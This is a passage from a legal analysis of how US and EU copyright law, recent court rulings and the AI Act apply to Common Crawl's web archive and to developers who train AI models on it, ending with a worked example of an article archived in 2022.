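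The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to circumvent technology that controls access to a copyrighted work. Ziff Davis argued that OpenAI did this by ignoring robots.txt, but Judge Stein dismissed the claim in December 2025, comparing the file to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass. A crawler that ignores robots.txt may still infringe copyright when it copies a page, and an explicit refusal in the file is good evidence that the crawler had no implied licence. If CCBot obeys robots.txt, as the foundation says, the ruling makes little difference to Common Crawl.

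Paywall scripts are a harder case. They are technology meant to control access, but the server sends the article before the script would run, and CCBot does nothing to disable the script. A publisher that checked subscriptions on its server would have a stronger claim against anyone who got past the check.

### Liability for what developers copy

Publishers may also want to hold Common Crawl responsible for what OpenAI and others did with the files. The Supreme Court made this much harder on 25 March 2026, when it decided *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Record companies had won $1 billion from Cox, an internet provider that kept serving customers it knew were downloading pirated music. The Court reversed the verdict on contributory infringement, the rule that makes one party liable for another's copying. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary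 Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that the rule now requires intent, which a plaintiff can prove only by showing that the defendant induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it.

To hold Common Crawl liable for a developer's infringement, publishers would first have to prove that the developer infringed, which depends on whether its training or downloads were fair use. They would then have to prove that the foundation intended the infringement. Publishers' letters to the foundation help less with this than they would have before *Cox*, because they mainly establish that it knew what developers were doing. The archive also has thousands of lawful uses, so it would be hard to describe as tailored to infringement.

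Inducement is the more promising claim. Digital Content Next accuses Common Crawl of "actively marketing" its datasets to companies that build AI, and the foundation's work on training data partly supports this. But encouraging people to train models is different from encouraging them to break the law. Common Crawl has publicly argued for years that training is lawful, and two federal judges have since ruled that training on books can be fair use. To prove inducement, a publisher would probably need internal messages in which staff admitted they believed training was unlawful.

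*Cox* has already changed the Times' case. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026) reports that the newspaper dropped its contributory infringement claim against OpenAI in June and proposed one against Microsoft instead. The Times alleges that Microsoft built a computing platform exclusively for OpenAI, designed to train its models. Such a platform fits the "tailored" test far better than a public archive does. The news publishers also allege that Microsoft sold OpenAI a copy of the index behind the Bing search engine, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers' summary-judgment brief alleges Microsoft sold OpenAI a copy* (2026).

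Another rule, vicarious liability, does not require intent. It applies when a defendant profits directly from someone else's infringement and has the right and ability to supervise it. Common Crawl charges nothing and cannot control a file once someone has downloaded it, so this claim looks weak too. But the News Media Alliance's demands could strengthen it, because banning AI uses and reserving the right to cut off offenders would give the foundation more power to supervise its users.

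None of this protects Common Crawl from a suit over the copies it makes and distributes itself. That is the publishers' most direct claim, and they would not need to prove intent.

### The suits against Brave

The closest American test of a supplier's liability is the litigation against Brave. Law360's summary combines the Times and "a group of regional newspapers" as plaintiffs, but *New York Times, Chicago Tribune Sue Brave Over AI Copyright Claims* (Katz, 2026) describes two separate suits, both filed in Manhattan on 2 November. The Times brought one, and Bot Mutiny's *Brave Sued by NYT, Daily News, Tribune, Sentinel* (2026) lists three plaintiffs in the other, the companies behind the Chicago Tribune, the Orlando Sentinel and New York's Daily News.

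News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, is fighting Brave in a third case. Brave filed the suit in San Francisco in March 2025, after News Corp sent it a cease-and-desist letter (Reuters, *News Corp sued by Brave Software, a Google search engine rival*, 2025). News Corp accused Brave of copyright infringement in counterclaims in that suit, although Tani's *News Corp accuses search engine Brave of AI copyright infringement* (2026) said in July that News Corp was suing Brave.

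Brave copies web pages into a search index and charges AI companies $5 per 1,000 searches for text from it. Some plans let customers keep the text. When the Times tested the service with one of its own articles, Brave returned 1,291 of the 1,295 words, according to Novaknown's *New York Times Sues Brave Over Selling Its Articles to AI Companies* (2026). Brave replies that every search engine has to copy pages, that newspapers want search engines to index them, and that the Google Books ruling protects this kind of copying. However, that ruling covered snippets, and Brave returned nearly the whole article in the Times's test.

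The Daily News group claims that Brave infringed copyright itself, is responsible for its customers' infringement, and circumvented access controls. Brave advertised one of its products as a way to "train foundation models", so the case may show whether such advertising counts as inducement after *Cox*. Common Crawl would face much the same question about its help to developers.

Brave is the easier target in most other ways. It sells the text and has never published its crawler's name. The crawler visits any page that Google's crawler may visit, so a newspaper can't block Brave without also disappearing from Google. Common Crawl tells publishers how to block its crawler, CCBot. But it also gives away billions of complete pages in bulk, while Brave answers one search at a time.

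A win for Brave would help Common Crawl a great deal, because a court that let a company sell whole articles would be unlikely to punish a nonprofit for giving them away. If Brave lost because of its fees or its hidden crawler, the ruling would help publishers much less against Common Crawl.

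## European opt-outs and text and data mining

A European court would check whether each copy met the written conditions of a copyright exception. Common Crawl could not ask the judge to weigh its nonprofit mission against publishers' losses, as it could under fair use. The two exceptions that matter most cover text and data mining. They come from the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), known as the DSM Directive, which member states had to write into their own laws.

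### The two exceptions and the archive

Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as universities, libraries and museums, copy works they have lawful access to and mine them for scientific research. Copyright owners cannot opt out. White and Bogataj Jančič explain in *Articles 3-4* that researchers may also keep their copies, and that neither a contract nor a technical lock can take that right away. Researchers must store the copies securely.

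Legislators added Article 4 quite late, after a proposal from the Dutch delegation, according to Margoni and Kretschmer. The exception is open to anyone, including companies, but its conditions are stricter. The person copying needs lawful access and may keep the copies only "for as long as is necessary" for the mining. The exception also doesn't apply if the owner has expressly reserved the use "in an appropriate manner". For works on the public web, Article 4 gives "machine-readable means" as an example.

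Common Crawl would struggle to qualify under Article 3. A research organisation must have research, or education that includes research, as its primary goal, and the foundation mainly collects data for other people to study. It could argue that building a dataset is itself research. That would make permanent storage easier to justify, but it is hard to see how files that anyone can download count as securely stored.

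Lawful access is the easiest Article 4 condition to meet, because the newspaper's server sends CCBot the page, although it is less clear whether access is lawful when a paywall script hides the article. The copying must also be for mining. The Budapest Court of Appeal has treated large-scale scraping and indexing as mining, according to Mondaq's *AI and the redefinition of law in code*. That helps Common Crawl somewhat, although its WARC files only store pages, without the analysis a search engine does to build its index.

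The time limit is harder to meet because the foundation keeps its crawls indefinitely. It could argue that somebody is always mining them, but on that reading the limit would never require an archive to delete anything.

Redistribution is the biggest problem. Both exceptions cover making copies and extracting data, but not offering the copies to the public. Even if CCBot's crawling were lawful, Common Crawl would need another legal basis to publish whole articles.

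European law may not apply to Common Crawl's own copying, because copyright is territorial and the foundation makes and stores its copies in the United States. A publisher could still try to sue in Europe over the downloads offered to Europeans. The text and data mining exceptions matter more for a model developer that downloads the archive to a computer in the EU, because that developer makes a new copy there.

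### The photograph in LAION's dataset

The leading German case, *Kneschke v. LAION*, involved Common Crawl's data, but the disputed copy was made later. LAION, a German nonprofit, used the archive to build the LAION-5B dataset in the second half of 2021, according to Morrison Foerster's *To Scrape or Not to Scrape?*. An archived web page normally contains the addresses of its pictures, often with short descriptions, but not the pictures themselves. LAION collected the addresses and descriptions, downloaded the pictures from the original websites, and used software to check that each description matched its picture. It then published 5.85 billion links with their descriptions, without the images.

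One link led to a picture by the photographer Robert Kneschke on a stock photo agency's website. Kneschke sued over LAION's download of that picture, so the judges did not have to decide whether Common Crawl's copy of the page was lawful.

The agency's terms barred visitors from using "automated programs, applets, bots or the like" on the site, as quoted by the law firm Dentons. Kneschke argued that this was a valid opt-out. The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the suit in September 2024 because the research exception covered LAION's copying. It held that the exception for temporary copies did not apply, but that the copying did serve text and data mining, according to Wolters Kluwer's *German Regional Court (Landgericht) of Hamburg paves the way*. The judges called it "doubtful" that LAION could also use the general exception, as heise online's *Laion versus stock photographer* reports,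 but they left that question open.

In December 2025, Hamburg's appeal court ruled that both text and data mining exceptions protected LAION, according to the court's own summary, *KI und Urheberrecht* (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, 2025). The agency's ban counted as Kneschke's because he had chosen to sell through the agency, but it was not machine-readable when LAION downloaded the picture.

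The ban was in the website's source code as well as its terms, so a program could read the words. According to CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig*, the court also required that a program be able to interpret the ban and leave the material alone as a result. The court put the burden of proof on Kneschke, who had not shown that programs could do this in the second half of 2021.

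This is a heavy burden for owners, who may have to reconstruct what crawlers could do several years earlier, but it should be lighter for more recent copies. A language model in 2026 can easily interpret a sentence that forbids scraping, so the same ban might count today. Open Future's *LAION Round 2* argues that programs can't act on opt-outs reliably without a shared vocabulary. The agency's terms illustrate the problem because they also prohibited indexing, so a crawler that obeyed them literally would have kept the agency's pictures out of search engines.

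On the research exception, the appeal court accepted that building the dataset was applied research. Companies could also use the dataset, but this made no difference because no company had a determining influence over LAION. Common Crawl could make the same argument about its donors, since the gifts from OpenAI and Anthropic do not show that either company controls the foundation.

The comparison is much weaker on redistribution. LAION published links, which stopped working if a photographer removed the picture from the web, whereas Common Crawl's users can still get the whole page after it is taken down. Kneschke's further appeal is pending before the Federal Supreme Court, which may change the test for opt-outs, but a case about links is unlikely to settle whether an archive may publish full copies.

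### Song lyrics inside a model

On 11 November 2025, a month before the Hamburg appeal ruling, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case about what a model retains after training. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, had sued over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple requests.

The court held that the models' weights contained copies of the lyrics. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the probabilities of the right tokens were often close to 100%. OpenAI relied on the German version of the Article 4 exception. The judges accepted that the exception covers copies made while preparing training data, but not lyrics that stay in the finished model, because keeping them there no longer serves any analysis. They also held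 OpenAI responsible for the answers, since users' simple prompts had not provoked the copying. The case has gone to the Munich appeal court.

The Munich and Hamburg rulings are fairly compatible, because the Munich ruling concerns a model and the Hamburg ruling a dataset. If the Munich ruling is right, opt-outs are irrelevant to memorised text. A songwriter who never opted out could still object to lyrics stored in a model, and one who had opted out could also object to the earlier copying.

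The Munich reasoning probably applies to few newspaper articles, because the publishers' experts in New York could extract so little text. When a model reproduces a whole song on request, that is much better evidence of a stored copy.

### Like Company v. Google

The EU's Court of Justice has not yet ruled on AI training. In the court's first generative AI case, Like Company, a Hungarian operator of news sites, accuses Google of using its articles to train the Gemini chatbot and to write answers. The example in the case is an article about a singer's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Gemini's summary included the dimensions of a pool that the article never mentioned.

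A Budapest court sent four questions to the Court of Justice, whose Grand Chamber heard the case on 10 March 2026, according to Google's lawyers at Hengeler Mueller (2026). Advocate General Maciej Szpunar published an opinion on 3 November, which advises the judges but does not decide the case. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) summarises it.

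In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) advised the judges not to answer the two questions about training. Nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. The company was also relying on a right for press publishers, separate from copyright, that covers only online uses of their publications, and Szpunar does not count training as an online use. He still says that Article 4 generally permits training, but warns in the introduction that some of his views on such hypothetical matters are provisional.

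*EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that, under the opinion, developers may not take works from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites, or get around technical barriers. Common Crawl probably doesn't count as an obviously illegal source, even if its redistribution turns out to be unlawful, because most of its pages were free to read on the publishers' own sites. A developer would have more trouble with an article that the archive still offers after the publisher has demanded its removal.

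The other limit is the opt-out. Szpunar accepts robots.txt as a valid way to reserve rights, along with Google-Extended, a label site owners can add to that file to refuse Google's AI uses. A ban in a site's terms might also be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret it. That condition resembles the Hamburg test, but it could favour publishers now that software can interpret text so well. It also challenges Common Crawl's position that it should not have to search terms of service for refusals.

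Rijo reports that Szpunar rejected Google's claim that publishers implicitly license free articles for chatbots to reuse. Judge Cote reasoned similarly in *Meltwater*. The opinion's main advice concerns live answers, which don't come from the archive. Such an answer may infringe if the chatbot bypassed a paywall, or if the wording follows an article so closely that nobody needs the original. The dolphin summary probably meets neither condition.

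The judges are deliberating and have set no date for a judgment. They often follow an advocate general's advice, and if they do here, they will leave the training questions unanswered. The *LAION* appeal could then be the next route to a binding answer, because Germany's Federal Supreme Court generally has to refer unclear points of EU law to the Court of Justice. Legislators could act first. A study for the European Parliament urged them to clarify or revise Article 4, according to Mondaq's *European Parliament's new study on generative AI and copyright*.

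### What developers must do under the AI Act

Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to have a copyright policy. In particular, they must use state-of-the-art technology to identify and comply with reservations under Article 4 of the DSM Directive. Article 53(1)(d) requires them to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. According to the act's preamble, the copyright duty applies wherever the company trained the model, but it is disputed whether this can extend European copyright rules to training in America.

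The European Commission published a template for the summary in July 2025. It treats public datasets and a developer's own crawling quite differently:

| Source of the text | What the developer has to disclose |
|---|---|
| A large public dataset, such as Common Crawl | The dataset's name and a link to it |
| The developer's own crawling | The crawlers' names, the period of collection, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |

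A public dataset counts as large if it supplies more than 3% of the public data used for a type of content, such as text. Common Crawl would easily pass that threshold in most language models. Smaller companies can list fewer of the domains they crawl themselves.

Szpunar describes these summaries as a way for owners to check whether developers have respected their opt-outs. They are a poor check for text from Common Crawl, because a publisher learns that a developer used the archive but not whether the part used included its website or whether its articles survived filtering. Searching the archive is also unreliable, since Common Crawl's search tool can miss pages that are still in the files. The template does require developers to describe how they respected opt-outs, but this can include the practices of their data suppliers. A developer could therefore truthfully answer that Common Crawl's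 crawler, CCBot, obeys robots.txt.

The code of practice leaves a similar gap. The Commission published this voluntary code in July 2025, and companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the act. Signatories promise to obey robots.txt and other widely used machine-readable opt-outs when they crawl the web or have someone crawl it for them. A developer that downloads an existing Common Crawl archive does neither, because Common Crawl chose and collected the pages for its own purposes.

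Under an earlier draft of the code, signatories would have committed to making reasonable efforts to find out whether the crawlers behind other people's datasets had followed robots.txt. The drafters removed that commitment from the final version. Signatories still need a copyright policy for all their training data, because the act requires one, but the code gives them no specific steps for checking an archive that someone else crawled.

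The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents and to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Publishers can complain to the Commission, but they would not receive the fine. To get damages or an injunction, they would normally have to bring a copyright claim in a national court, where the outcome would depend on how the court interprets Article 4.

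### An article archived in 2022

Suppose a French newspaper publishes an article in 2022 that anyone can read for free. Its robots.txt file does not mention CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, which copies the page. The newspaper blocks CCBot in 2024, but in 2026 a developer in Paris downloads the 2022 crawl and trains a model on it.

The special right for press publishers no longer helps the newspaper. It lasts two years from the January after publication, so it expired at the end of 2024. The article's copyright will last for decades, so the developer needs the text and data mining exception in Article 4. Whether the newspaper's 2024 block removes that protection depends on how a court interprets Article 4.

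| Reading of Article 4 | Does the 2024 block stop the 2026 training? |
|---|---|
| The opt-out had to exist when CCBot copied the page. | No |
| The opt-out had to exist when the developer copied the page, and it applies to the article wherever the copy is. | Yes |
| The date of the developer's copy counts, but robots.txt protects only pages taken from the newspaper's own site. | No |
| The date of the developer's copy counts, but a block binds only the crawler it names. | No, unless the newspaper also named the developer's crawler |

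The second reading fits the wording best. Article 4 exempts particular acts of copying, so the developer needs an exemption for the copy it makes in 2026, even if CCBot's earlier copy was exempt. The condition also refers to "the use of works" and does not mention where the copy came from. The Hamburg appeal court's ruling offers some support, since the court assessed the agency's ban at the time of LAION's own download, not at the time of Common Crawl's earlier visit. But LAION took the picture from the agency's live website, so the court had no reason to consider a copy taken from an archive.

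The fourth reading is the newspaper's biggest risk. An owner must reserve rights "expressly", and a robots.txt line that blocks CCBot does not obviously reserve them against training by everyone else. The newspaper would be safer with a general statement against AI training. Cornelißen reports that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to respect a common robots.txt signal for this purpose. A signal that covers AI training regardless of who does the crawling would suit an archive much better than a list of crawler names.

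Developers can fairly object that the files they download contain no trace of the later refusal. Common Crawl saves the robots.txt files it receives, but the newspaper's file from 2022 would show no block. To find the later block, a developer would have to check the newspaper's current file or a more recent crawl. That is manageable because the files are small and a developer needs only one per site, however many pages it has. Some mistakes would remain, for instance where a web address has changed hands and the new owner's file has nothing to do with the old articles.

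The newspaper's case is weaker if the developer downloaded the crawl in 2023, before the block. That copy was lawful on any of the four readings, provided the developer met Article 4's other conditions. A court could decide that the developer may keep using it for as long as the mining requires. Or it could treat the copies made during training in 2026 as new acts, which the newspaper had by then refused to allow. The text supports the stricter view slightly better, because permission to retain a file does not clearly include copying it again for a new model.

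If the developer had also finished training in 2023, the block would have come too late under every reading. The newspaper could then object only if the model had memorised the article, as in the Munich case, or repeated its wording in an answer.
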